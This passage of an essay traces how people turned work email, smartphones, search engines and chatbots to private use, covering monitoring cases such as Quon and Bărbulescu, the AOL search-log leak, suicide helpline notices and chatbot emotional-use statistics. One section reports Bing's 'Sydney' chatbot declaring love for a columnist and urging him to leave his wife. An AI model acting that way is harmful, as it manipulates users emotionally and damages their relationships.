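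Many employers adopted this combination. It was practical for both sides, since staff could email home about dinner and managers did not have to punish them for it. But it also let employers read the private messages they permitted. In a 2007 survey of 304 US companies by the American Management Association and the ePolicy Institute, 43 percent monitored email and 28 percent had dismissed someone for misusing it.

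Some employers promised to keep staff email private. Pillsbury, an American food company, repeatedly told its employees that their email was confidential and that it would not fire them over its contents. It then fired Michael Smyth anyway over angry messages he had sent his supervisor about the company's sales managers. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that Smyth had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those messages, despite the company's promises.

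### City of Ontario v. Quon

The US Supreme Court considered private messages on an employer's equipment in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). In 2001 the city of Ontario, California, issued text-messaging pagers to members of its police SWAT team to help them respond quickly to emergencies. Under its service contract, the city paid extra when a pager exceeded a monthly character limit. The city's computer policy warned employees not to expect privacy in email or internet use, and a police lieutenant told officers that the city would treat text messages the same way.

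Sergeant Jeff Quon soon went over the limit. The lieutenant told him the city could audit his messages, but said he did not intend to if Quon paid the extra charge. Quon paid, and went over again in several later months. Eventually the lieutenant got tired of collecting the money, and the police chief decided to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. The department asked the wireless company for transcripts of Quon's messages from August and September 2002.

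Most of the messages were private, and some were sexually explicit. Quon had exchanged messages with his wife and with a police dispatcher he was romantically involved with. The chief referred the matter to internal affairs, where an investigator removed the messages Quon had sent off duty and read the rest. In August, Quon had sent or received 456 messages during working hours, and no more than 57 of them were about work.

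Quon argued that the city had violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The Court ruled unanimously for the city. It assumed for the sake of argument that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy, but did not decide the question, because the justices were wary of setting a broad rule while technology and workplace habits were still changing.

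The Court then applied a test from *O'Connor v. Ortega*, a 1987 case about a search of a public employee's office. The test requires an employer to have a legitimate work-related reason for the search and to use methods that are reasonably related to that reason and not excessively intrusive. Finding out whether officers were paying for work messages themselves was a legitimate reason. Reading two months of transcripts was an efficient way to do it, and the investigator had limited the intrusion by removing the off-duty messages. The Court added that a police officer should have expected someone might examine his messages.

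A lower court had ruled for Quon because the city could have used less intrusive methods, such as warning him that it would audit his messages for the following month. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a search can be reasonable even if it is not the least intrusive option.

The audit resembles function creep. It started as a question about a pager contract and ended with an internal investigator reading a man's private messages, although each step had an explanation. Under its test, the Court examined the reason for the search but gave the city considerable discretion once it found that reason acceptable. The case applies only to government employers, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private companies.

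### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest. At his employer's request, he opened an account on Yahoo Messenger, an instant messaging service, to answer customers' questions. He had signed a copy of the company's internal rules, which prohibited any personal use of its computers. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice saying that it had dismissed another employee for private use of the internet and telephone, and that it had a duty to monitor its employees' work.

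From 5 to 13 July the company recorded Bărbulescu's messages. When managers confronted him, he replied in writing that he had used the account only for work. They then produced a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and his fiancée, some of which were intimate. It also contained a few messages he had sent his fiancée from a personal account. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

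Bărbulescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. In 2016 a chamber of the court ruled against him by six votes to one. In 2017 the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases, ruled in his favour by eleven votes to six.

The employer was a private company, so the question was whether Romania's courts had protected his rights by fairly balancing them against the company's interests. The Grand Chamber listed what national courts should consider in such cases:

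- whether the employer told the employee clearly and in advance that it might monitor communications, and how
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it recorded only the flow of messages or also their content
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which need to be stronger for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for the employee, and how the employer used the results
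- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice.

The Romanian courts had not dealt properly with these points. They had not established whether Bărbulescu saw the notice before the recording began, and nothing suggested that anyone had told him the company might read the messages themselves. They also had not identified a specific reason for the monitoring. The six dissenting judges thought the Romanian courts had struck a fair balance.

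The company's ban restricted how Bărbulescu could use the computer, but it did not settle what the company was allowed to read. An employee who breaks a rule can still have a right to private correspondence, just as an employee who takes a personal call at work does not agree to let a manager listen in. The Grand Chamber did not decide whether such a strict ban left him with any reasonable expectation of privacy, but held that, in any case, an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

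The company might have been able to tell whether Bărbulescu was breaking the rule from records of how much he used the account and whom he wrote to, without reading what he had told his fiancée. The Supreme Court in *Quon* had declined to require the least intrusive method, but the Grand Chamber told national courts to ask whether a less intrusive one was available.

Under the judgment, employers may still prohibit personal use, and may monitor messages if they have good reasons, give notice and keep the intrusion proportionate. Bărbulescu received €1,365 for costs but no damages, because the Grand Chamber considered the finding in his favour sufficient. European employers must now consider these principles, along with newer rules, before reading staff conversations with AI tools.

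### The five questions for email

ARPA built its network for sharing computers, and employers later supplied email for business. Bărbulescu's account was meant only for answering customers, but he still used it for private messages. Stating a tool's purpose clearly is therefore not enough to control how people use it.

Users made most of the change themselves. Unlike the telephone companies and the French telephone administration, which came to profit from private talk, an employer earned nothing directly when its staff wrote to their families. However, the Court in *Quon* observed that many employers tolerate personal use because it often makes workers more efficient.

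People used work email for private talk because it was free to them, was already open on their desks, and let them write alone to someone whose face they could not see. Only the last of these reasons has much to do with feelings. Email also left a written record, which was useful for business but made private talk risky.

Employers responded by prohibiting personal use, then usually tolerated a limited amount while keeping the power to read the messages. People came to send everyday personal messages from work but had reason to be careful with intimate ones. The Court in *Quon* noted that employees who wanted to communicate privately could increasingly afford their own phones. By then, though, devices such as the BlackBerry had begun to carry office email home, so work and personal tools were already becoming harder to separate.

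## The smartphone

Firms bought the BlackBerry, a pocket-sized email device, so that staff could handle work messages away from their desks. It let people do office work at home, and the smartphones that replaced it also let them carry on their private lives at work. Many people came to keep these phones beside them all day. Employers then tried to divide a single phone into a work part and a personal part.

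### Email in a pocket

Research in Motion, the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry, first aimed it at "mobile information professionals" in fields such as law, consulting and investment banking, according to *Crackberries*, an early report by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates on their research into its use. By November 2004 the device had two million users.

New messages appeared on a BlackBerry automatically, so users did not have to connect to the office to check for them. Because the device was silent and worked with text, someone who would never have taken a phone call in a meeting could still glance at email.

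Telephone companies had already promoted mobile devices as a way to combine work and family. *All Work and No Play* (Inanç, 2009) describes a 1997 AT&T commercial in which a mother is about to leave to meet clients. Her three daughters want to go to the beach, and one asks when she can be a client. The mother takes them to the beach and joins the meeting from there by mobile phone. The commercial presented this as freedom but left out what would happen once clients knew they could reach her there.

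### How a convenience became an obligation

In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) examined how mobile email affected professionals' control over when and where they worked. Their early report describes 69 interviews with all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 other investment professionals and eight spouses. They also began going through one or two days of participants' messages with them. In *CrackBerrys*, a talk on the research, Yates (2014) said that people checked their devices often but tended to answer messages in batches unless something was urgent.

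Most users liked the BlackBerry. They said it reduced stress because they could follow what was happening at work and catch problems early. They felt they were monitoring the office rather than being monitored by it. But they also expected colleagues to read messages within hours, and felt growing pressure to be available themselves.

In an invented example, a lawyer answers a colleague's email at nine in the evening because it takes a minute and clears her mind. The colleague learns that she reads email at nine, and sends the next question then. Others in the team do the same. After a few months, a lawyer who does not answer until morning seems to need an excuse. Nobody ordered the team to work in the evening, but their voluntary replies have together created a rule. This is the autonomy paradox, in which professionals chose to work anywhere and at any time, treated this as evidence of their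 independence, and ended up working all the time, wherever they were.

According to the early report, however, the participants regarded the rising pressure as separate from their own use of the device. Inanç reported a contrary finding in a master's dissertation. The ten service workers Inanç interviewed said that their work and private lives had already been blurred, and that the BlackBerry had brought them only advantages. They may have been right about their own jobs, but if people tend not to notice their own part in raising expectations, interviews with satisfied users would probably miss it.

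The device also affected people differently. Mazmanian (2009), in *Understanding the BlackBerry*, followed two groups at one footwear and clothing company for more than three years after they received BlackBerrys. Constant access led the company's lawyers to constrain each other, while its travelling sales staff gained autonomy and personal time. Mazmanian attributes the difference partly to what clients, colleagues and superiors expected, and partly to whether people thought being constantly available was part of their job.

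The BlackBerry brought work into private life, the reverse of Minitel chat in the office, and so accustomed people to having the device with them. Yates mentions BlackBerrys at weekend soccer games and the symphony, and spouses who woke at three in the morning to find their partners checking messages. Someone who already has a device in bed for work can write to a friend without fetching another one.

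### The phone as a home

Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its app store a year later, and the smartphone soon became a general consumer product. *The Global Smartphone* (Miller, Abed Rabho and colleagues, 2021), an anthropological study, is the fullest account of what people then did with it. Eleven researchers worked in ten places, including neighbourhoods in Dublin, Milan, Kampala, Shanghai and Yaoundé, for about 16 months each. They concentrated on older people, so the book is a useful corrective to the idea that only the young are attached to their phones.

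Miller and colleagues argue that a smartphone is better understood as a place where people live than as a device they use. They call it the "Transportal Home", a home that people carry with them and from which they can move quickly to other places. In their example, a person at a restaurant becomes absorbed in a phone, and their dining companion is annoyed because the person has, in effect, gone home without saying goodbye.

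Some of the evidence that people treat the phone as a home comes from how they talk about it. A woman in Santiago told the researchers that she cleaned her phone every day by deleting photographs and videos. People in Yaoundé described tidying their contacts with the French expression for doing housework, and spoke of people they would no longer allow into their home, meaning their phone. The idea also fits people whose physical home is far away or insecure. Sicilians in Milan found it easier to accept living there because their phones kept them in touch with Sicily. Older people who had left their friends behind and moved to Shanghai to look after grandchildren also found some security in their phones.

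Miller and colleagues go further than domestication theory by treating the smartphone as a home in itself, made mostly by its user. Two phones of the same model are identical in the shop, but their owners then choose apps, change settings and add their own photographs, messages and reading. They argue that these changes affect people's experience far more than the algorithms that adapt a phone to its owner.

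The method makes that conclusion more likely, since the researchers lived among users and, as they acknowledge, did not directly study the companies. They also point out where the comparison with a home fails. Companies collect data from phones, employers may expect staff to answer after hours, and a child bullied at school can no longer escape the bullies by going home.

### Closeness to people and attachment to the device

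Many of the book's findings about intimacy concern the people users reach through their phones. At the Brazilian fieldsite, cousins, aunts and uncles who had once met only at Christmas, weddings and funerals now chatted all the time. A woman in her sixties in Kyoto expected her phone to become more precious as she aged, because her friends would not be living next door. Mr Hong, a retired civil servant in Shanghai, was dignified in person but had saved more than 100 stickers and animated pictures, which he used to apologise to friends or tease his grandson. He sometimes wished he could use them in face-to-face conversation. Miller and colleagues also suggest that phones helped people in China form relationships with strangers and share secrets with them that they would not tell anyone who knew them.

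Many BlackBerry users had become emotionally attached to their devices, according to *MIT Sloan study asks*, a 2007 MIT News article on Mazmanian's research. One man dropped his onto a railway track and jumped down to get it without really thinking about the danger, which surprised him afterwards. Miller and colleagues describe the phone as almost an extension of the person, because it takes over some of the work of memory and fills up with its owner's interests. A woman in Ireland admitted that she had walked more since getting a step counter because she liked to impress the app.

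Attachment to a phone or app can be hard to tell apart from attachment to the people reached through it. When Nura, a woman in East Jerusalem, temporarily lost her connection to WhatsApp, she felt shock and something like physical pain. She might have missed the app itself, the people she reached through it, or both. Some Japanese men kept their old mobile phones after retirement as a physical link to the social world of their working lives, so their attachment to the phones could have been partly an attachment to former colleagues.

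If someone's phone were replaced overnight with an identical one containing the same contacts and messages, they would still feel as close to their sister. The case of a chatbot is less clear, because the software itself answers and there may be no other person to be close to. Miller and colleagues thought in 2021 that AI chatbots might one day have a place in friendship or even therapy, but that their impact so far was limited.

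### What made private use easy

A smartphone, unlike a Minitel in a shared room, usually has one owner, who can put a password on it and keep it in a pocket. But this depends on money and custom. In the part of Kampala that the book covers, many people shared phones with relatives and friends, and some older couples in Shanghai did not mind which of their phones had a particular app because they did everything together.

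The phone is also always there. Miller and colleagues call this "Perpetual Opportunism", meaning that people can act on a thought as soon as they have it. Someone who wants to tell a friend about a bad meeting can do so from the corridor a minute later, before the feeling passes.

A small screen held close to the body is difficult for others to read, and typing on it makes no sound. Passengers on a crowded commuter train in Japan could each be having a private conversation. So could workers in an open-plan office, where colleagues would overhear a phone call and might notice a personal message on a large monitor.

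Finally, many phones hold both work and personal accounts. A message from a manager can appear above one from a husband, and a person can answer both, moving between them so easily that it hardly feels like a decision. These features were not specific to any one app, so they were available to chatbots too. Microsoft has found that people use its Copilot chatbot differently on phones and on desktop computers.

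### Separating work from private life

Employers had to deal with staff mixing work and personal communication on the same phone. Some staff read work email on their own phones, an arrangement known as "bring your own device", while others wrote to their families on company phones. A lost phone could expose clients' files, and an employer searching company records could uncover details of an employee's marriage, as happened with Sergeant Quon's pager messages.

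One response was device management, software that lets an employer control phones remotely. An administrator can require a passcode, block certain apps or erase a lost phone. This is reasonable for a phone the company owns, but much more intrusive on an employee's own phone, where erasing the whole device would destroy family photographs along with the work email.

Phone makers therefore developed ways for employers to manage only part of a phone. On Android phones, a work profile is a separate area with its own apps and accounts. Work apps carry a small badge, and the same phone can hold two copies of an app, one for work and one for personal use. The employer can erase the work profile or stop people from copying files out of it, but on an employee's own phone it cannot see personal apps and photographs. The employee can switch the work profile off for the evening. Apple similarly separates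 managed and personal data. Other employers issue a second phone, which separates the two most clearly as long as people are willing to carry both.

There are good technical reasons to expect such arrangements to separate data. The BlackBerry studies cannot directly show whether they also keep work out of people's private lives, because most of the evidence is older than work profiles, but what evidence there is is discouraging. MIT News reports that partners at one firm discussed their BlackBerry use at an annual retreat and agreed on guidelines for themselves, but then could not stop using the devices during the firm's own meetings.

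Yates recommended firmer rules, such as banning BlackBerrys from meetings and holding emails written at 3 a.m. until 7 a.m., but Yates's talk offers no trial of them. The rules at least address the right problem, because switching off a work profile does little for an employee whose colleagues still expect an answer. *What do we know about limiting after-hours availability expectations and work-related connectivity?*, a systematic review, notes that such expectations can come from explicit demands or from workplace norms. It finds that they are associated with stress, work-life conflict, and emotional exhaustion, although this does not show which causes which.

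A work profile also doesn't separate messages by topic. If an employee uses the work chat app to tell a colleague about a divorce, the conversation is on the employer's side of the phone. The same would be true of a conversation with an AI assistant that the employer had installed there, even if the employee confided in it outside working hours on their own phone.

### Who changed the phone's use

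The BlackBerry's maker and the firms that supplied it agreed that it was for professionals' email. Later smartphones had no such narrow purpose. By 2021, ordinary telephone calls were only a small part of what people did with them, so even the name "smartphone" had become misleading.

Responsibility for the change is shared unusually widely. Employers gave staff email devices to carry, and staff came to expect replies from each other as more of them answered. Apple, Google and other companies built general-purpose phones, and users chose what to put on them. The change probably depended most on people keeping their phones with them, since a password or a small screen is of little use for private talk if the device is in another room.

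Phone makers profited from private use and designed for it. Employers could no longer separate work from personal life by keeping work tools at the office, so they mostly accepted that employees would use the same phone for both and tried to protect company data on it. This was less ambitious than the old bans on personal email, and it left employees with more privacy on their own phones than they had on office computers.

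People of all ages now keep a phone close by, but manners around its use have been slower to settle. In the early BlackBerry interviews, people at both firms agreed that using the device in face-to-face meetings was rude, but they did it anyway. The researchers found little sign that they had ever told each other they thought so.

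## The search box

A search engine finds web pages that match a few typed words and returns them as a ranked list. Unlike the telephone, email or the smartphone, it does not connect the user to another person, yet people have typed into it fears and questions they might not have raised with anyone they knew. For years, search companies could answer such queries only with links and fixed notices. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users began to get conversational replies.

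### The AOL logs

In August 2006 AOL, an American internet company, published a file of its customers' searches for academics to study. AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the note that came with the file, counts 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May, or about 32 per user. Each line gave a query and the time, and if the user had clicked on a result, the website and its position in the list. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but the number stayed the same for all three months, so anyone could read one person's searches in order.

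In the New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe how they identified an AOL user from her searches. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. None of these queries identified her on its own, but together they led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When a reporter read some of the searches to her, she recognised them and said, "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

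Other users had typed in identifying details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the release. MediaPost reported that the group's preliminary analysis found 175 searches that appeared to contain Social Security numbers and 10,835 that appeared to contain street addresses.

AOL soon removed the file, but copies were already circulating. The company apologized, calling the release "a screw up" and saying that nobody had vetted it properly (Arrington, *AOL*, 2006). Its chief technology officer resigned about two weeks later (Reuters, *AOL CTO resigns, company to review data policy*, 2006).

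### What people typed when nobody seemed to be listening

Most of the queries that Barbaro and Zeller quote are ordinary, such as searches about songs, calorie counting and termites. But one user typed "depression and medical leave", and another typed "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". The second user typed the worry itself, which is a strange way to look for a document, since an article on the subject would more likely be called something like "signs of an affair".

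A search engine made this easy because people could type anything into it, at no extra cost, without shocking anyone. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* notes that online help appeals to suicidal people because it is immediate, informal and anonymous. According to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline. Some 70 percent score above the threshold for severe suicidal thinking, but fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the helpline by phone or chat. Although some may already have had help elsewhere, many people were willing to describe suicidal thoughts to a web form without taking the next step towards talking to somebody.

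Searches were less private than they seemed. AOL kept each customer's queries for a month so that customers could review them and the company could improve its search engine. The published file came from a separate system for AOL's own researchers. Earlier in 2006, the US Justice Department had demanded search data from several companies for a court case. Google successfully resisted, but AOL and others complied. As with email at work, people had left a written record of private matters on a company's computers, but few seem to have thought of searching as writing to anyone.

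### A query is not a statement of fact

In *Everybody Lies* (2017), the economist and former Google data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz made the best-known case for learning about private life from searches. He argued that people have reasons to flatter themselves in surveys but little reason to be dishonest in a search, because they want useful results. Much of his evidence came from Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is without revealing who typed it. For example, he found that Americans searched for "sexless marriage" about three and a half times as often as for "unhappy marriage".

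This suggests that sexless marriage troubles many people who do not discuss it openly. It does not show how many marriages are sexless, because people search for what worries or puzzles them and seldom for what is going well.

Treating a query as a fact about the person who typed it is also risky. Thelma Arnold often looked up medical conditions for her friends to ease their anxieties, and her searches about nicotine were for a friend who needed to stop smoking. A stranger who read her searches for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar" might have thought she was seriously ill.

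Wong, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet*, used the AOL file to check what people opened after searching with the word "suicide". They found 5,526 such queries from 1,625 users, about 0.25 percent of everyone in the file. Entertainment was the largest category of pages opened, at 30 percent, and included an adult website with "suicide" in its name and a shop selling parts for a type of car door. Scientific information made up 18 percent, and community resources, such as prevention and support groups, 15 percent. Some of the other searches were plainly about methods, so the word had some value as a sign of danger, but on its own it was a poor guide to what a person intended.

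Averaging over many people removes only some of these errors. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, cite studies in which suicide-related searches rose before national suicide rates did. A 2017 study, *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, reached the opposite conclusion.

Mistakes about one person can do more damage. In a legal commentary on the AOL release, FindLaw pointed out that a false inference can harm a searcher as much as a true one. For example, others might wrongly conclude that someone who looked up AIDS has the disease. Similarly, an employer who found "depression and medical leave" in an employee's search history could assume the employee was depressed, when the employee might be a manager preparing to help someone else.

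### Crisis-line notices

Search companies could offer a telephone number without knowing exactly what a user meant. Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010) traces the idea to an email from an American mother who had struggled to find the poison-control number after her daughter swallowed something. In late 2009 Google began displaying that number above the results of relevant searches. Employees whose lives had been affected by suicide then suggested a similar notice for suicide prevention. eSchool News' *‘Suicide’ query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010) reports that Google introduced it in the United States on 31 March 2010.

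By November the helpline had reported a 9 percent increase in legitimate calls, and Google was extending its suicide and poison notices to 13 more countries. The 9 percent figure is encouraging but weak evidence, because Google did not say what period it covered or how many people would have called anyway.

In *Equal access to online information?*, Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019) later measured how often the notice appeared. In 2017, they used software on servers in 11 countries to imitate people using Google. Some searches were potentially harmful, such as those for suicide methods, and others were for help in overcoming suicidal thoughts. After harmful searches, the notice appeared 92 percent of the time in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia, but 22 percent in Germany and 11 percent in India. It never appeared in Canada. In Singapore, it appeared after 92 percent of harmful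 searches in English and none in Mandarin.

The researchers repeated the test in 2021 with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries. *Algorithms without frontiers?*, by Scherr, Arendt and Haim, reports that the share of harmful searches that brought up the notice in Germany had risen to about 90 percent, and that Canada now had the notice too. Large gaps remained between languages. Within the United States, the notice appeared after 68 percent of help-seeking searches in English but only 25 percent of those in Spanish. In India, it appeared after every harmful search in English, 13 percent of those in Hindi and none in Telugu.

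In most places, someone looking for help was less likely to see the notice than someone looking for a method. Google may have wanted to avoid showing it to people who did not need it. Scherr and colleagues argue that this caution is misplaced, because showing the notice unnecessarily does little harm, but a person who needs it and doesn't see it could die.

Other search engines showed helplines less often than Google. In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues tried ten queries in English and ten in Spanish in March 2021. Google showed hotline information for 55 percent of them, Bing for 35 percent and DuckDuckGo, which promotes itself as more private, for 10 percent. With only 20 queries per search engine, these percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

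### Did the notices help?

Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined what people searched for next. They used ten months of Bing searches from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a smaller set of records that included Google searches. At the time, Google displayed helpline notices in all four places but Bing displayed them only in the United States and Britain, which allowed a comparison.

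Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign that the notices did harm and little sign that they helped. Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6 percent made another suicide-related search later, compared with 40.1 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People searched more for prevention information when more of the ordinary results were prevention pages. The researchers therefore recommended keeping the notices and moving prevention pages higher in the results.

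Search records do not show whether anyone called the telephone number on the screen, because people can call it without clicking on anything. The finding is therefore about searching, and does not rule out that the notices prevented some suicides, which is the outcome that matters most.

Onie and colleagues bought search advertisements that led to the American helpline, so they could count calls. Over 16 days in 2019, the advertisement appeared 16,505 times and produced 664 clicks and 101 calls. Google's own notice probably often appeared above it, although the researchers could not check. If so, some people passed over the notice and then used the advertisement to reach the same helpline.

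Their second campaign, in Australia in 2022, also covered searches that did not mention suicide, such as "feeling so alone" and "debt". These searches accounted for about 90 percent of the times the advertisement appeared. People clicked on it after 5.1 percent of them, compared with 3.5 percent of searches that expressed suicidal thoughts directly. Not everyone who types "debt" is in distress, but a notice that appears only for explicit words will miss many people who are. Google has since used a language model to recognise more of the ways people describe a crisis.

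### Bing declares its love

Microsoft (2023) described the new Bing as "an AI-enhanced web search experience". It summarised search results, let users chat with a model made by OpenAI, and could write poems, jokes and letters. Microsoft released it to a limited group of testers in February 2023 and at first did not limit the length of conversations.

One tester was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, who talked to the chatbot for about two hours. It wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved Roose and that he should leave his wife. Roose had deliberately steered it away from search as a test, including by asking about its hidden "shadow self". But he had not asked it to declare love for him, and he could not easily get it to drop the subject.

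Microsoft had already said in a post on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. It explained that this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes reflected the user's tone.

Both problems arise because such a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. An emotional reply becomes part of the input for the next one, and the user's response may push the conversation further in the same direction. This build-up doesn't happen with a search engine that treats every query separately.

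### Five turns, then six

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* defines a turn as one question from the user and one reply from Bing. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so that it would not confuse the model. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

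The five-turn limit therefore had little effect on most people looking for information, but it ended every long conversation, including any in which someone was confiding. It did not restrict the subject, so a user could still describe an unhappy marriage in five turns and start again, but the chatbot would have forgotten the first conversation. This made it harder for Bing to serve as a confidant, although Microsoft had presented the limit as a way to prevent confusion, not attachment.

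The change drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Some users complained that Microsoft had taken away the chatbot's personality. Within days, the company said it intended to bring back longer chats and was looking for a responsible way to do so. It also began testing a choice of tone, which Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* describes as ranging from "Precise", for short answers focused on search, to "Creative", for longer, chattier ones.

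Microsoft then raised the limits in small steps:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |

A Microsoft executive announcing the 8 March increase said that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given the company the confidence to expand its testing (Digital Trends, 2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports the last increase in the table, by which point both limits had tripled.

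The episode is poor evidence on whether a turn limit protects people. Microsoft's posts give no figures on distress or attachment before and after the change, and the company was improving the model at the same time, so fewer strange replies would not show that the limit had worked.

### Receiving a confidence and answering it

Suppose a woman types "my husband does not love me any more". In 2006 a search engine would have returned articles and perhaps a forum where other people described their marriages. She might have found comfort in them, but nobody had written them for her. A chatbot can ask what happened and respond to the details of her answer, which gives her a reason to add more.

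The exchange may help her more than a list of links would. According to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, suicidal people have found formal online help too impersonal and too focused on information. A chatbot at least responds to what the person wrote. It can also clear up some of a query's ambiguity. If Arnold had typed "hand tremors" into a chatbot, it could have asked whether the tremors were hers.

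A conversation leaves a much fuller record than a search query, and the reply can influence what the person does next. A search company can be blamed for which pages it ranks highly, but other people usually wrote those pages. By contrast, Microsoft's own product, Bing, generated the messages urging Roose to leave his wife, and a helpline number like those shown above search results would not have corrected that advice.

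### How the use of search changed

Search companies built their engines to find documents, but users began typing private worries into them without encouragement. They could do this because no one seemed to be listening. In Bing's case, Microsoft made the larger change by adding a system that replied, and the length of the conversation mattered as well as its privacy.

The companies mostly tolerated private searches and kept records of them. Google added notices for some people in danger. It now acknowledges in *More mental health resources for the moments you need them* that people often turn to its search engine "in some of their most vulnerable moments". Microsoft responded to Bing's behaviour by restricting conversations, then gradually relaxed the restriction.

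People now commonly ask search engines about an illness or a failing marriage. They had less time to form habits with Bing Chat, because Microsoft soon moved the chatbot beyond search. In November 2023 Microsoft renamed it "Copilot", the name it was also giving to its AI assistant for office work.

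## General-purpose chatbots

When Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations, it could argue that people came to a search engine for answers and usually found them within five turns. People use general-purpose chatbots for many purposes, and can type a worry into the same box as a request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. These chatbots also spread quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022, as Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Companionship*.

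Conversations about feelings make up a small share of general-purpose chatbot use. It is harder to say how many people have such conversations, how they start and whether one leads to another.

### How common is emotional use?

Most of the figures come from chatbot companies, which use software to sort conversations in bulk. The companies counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

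*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists, appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper in September 2025. The researchers classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, and found that 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. This figure probably misses some emotional use, because people often mention their feelings while asking for something else. If someone describes a miserable quarrel while asking for help softening an email, a classifier could easily count the message as a request for writing help.

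Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and classed 2.9 percent of them as "affective". It defines these as personal conversations that people start because of an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

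The 2.9 percent includes some conversations that are only loosely emotional. The coaching category covered job-search strategies, and some of the "counselling" conversations came from people using Claude to draft clinical documents. The figure may also leave out some emotional conversations, because Anthropic removed creative writing before counting and some people may write about their own troubles in a story.

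In April 2026 Anthropic reported that people sought personal guidance in about 6 percent of Claude conversations. Personal guidance is a different category from emotional use, because a person can ask whether to accept a job or how to pay off a debt without discussing their feelings. The figure therefore does not show that emotional use had doubled in a year.

Microsoft's Copilot report, *It's About Time* (2025), covers 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. It is more useful for showing when people raise personal subjects than how often they do so overall. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour of the day, while work and technology dominated on desktop computers during office hours. Conversations about relationships increased around Valentine's Day, and philosophical questions became more common late at night. People can therefore use the same chatbot for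 work at a desk and for more personal matters on a phone, which fits earlier findings on the privacy and constant presence of smartphones.

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for sexual roleplay can vary widely with the sample. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual roleplay was the second most common use. Anthropic's figure for romantic and sexual roleplay combined was less than 0.1 percent of conversations. Part of the gap is explained by Anthropic training Claude to discourage such roleplay. People whose conversations end up in a research dataset may also differ from ordinary customers.

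### From conversations to people

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. Suppose each user has 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and each conversation has an independent 3 percent chance of being emotional. The probability that a user has no emotional conversations that month is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent, so about 46 percent of users would have at least one.

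Real conversations are not independent. Someone going through a divorce may bring it up every evening, while others never mention anything personal. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that emotional conversations appear to be concentrated among more engaged users. The table below keeps the total at 60 emotional conversations and changes who has them.

| Who has the 60 emotional conversations | People with at least one |
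|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance | About 46 in 100 |
| Ten people have half, and the other 90 share the rest | About 35 in 100 |
| Ten people have all of them | About 10 in 100 |

The result also depends on the number of conversations. If each person had only five a month, the first row's assumption of equal chances would give about 14 people in 100.

The meaning of the 3 percent also depends on how concentrated emotional conversations are among users. In the first row, most people who have them have one or two a month, perhaps after a bad day. In the last row, ten people have about six each, and some of them might be giving the chatbot an intimate role. The share of conversations alone does not distinguish these cases. Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, so its 2.9 percent figure could reflect either one.

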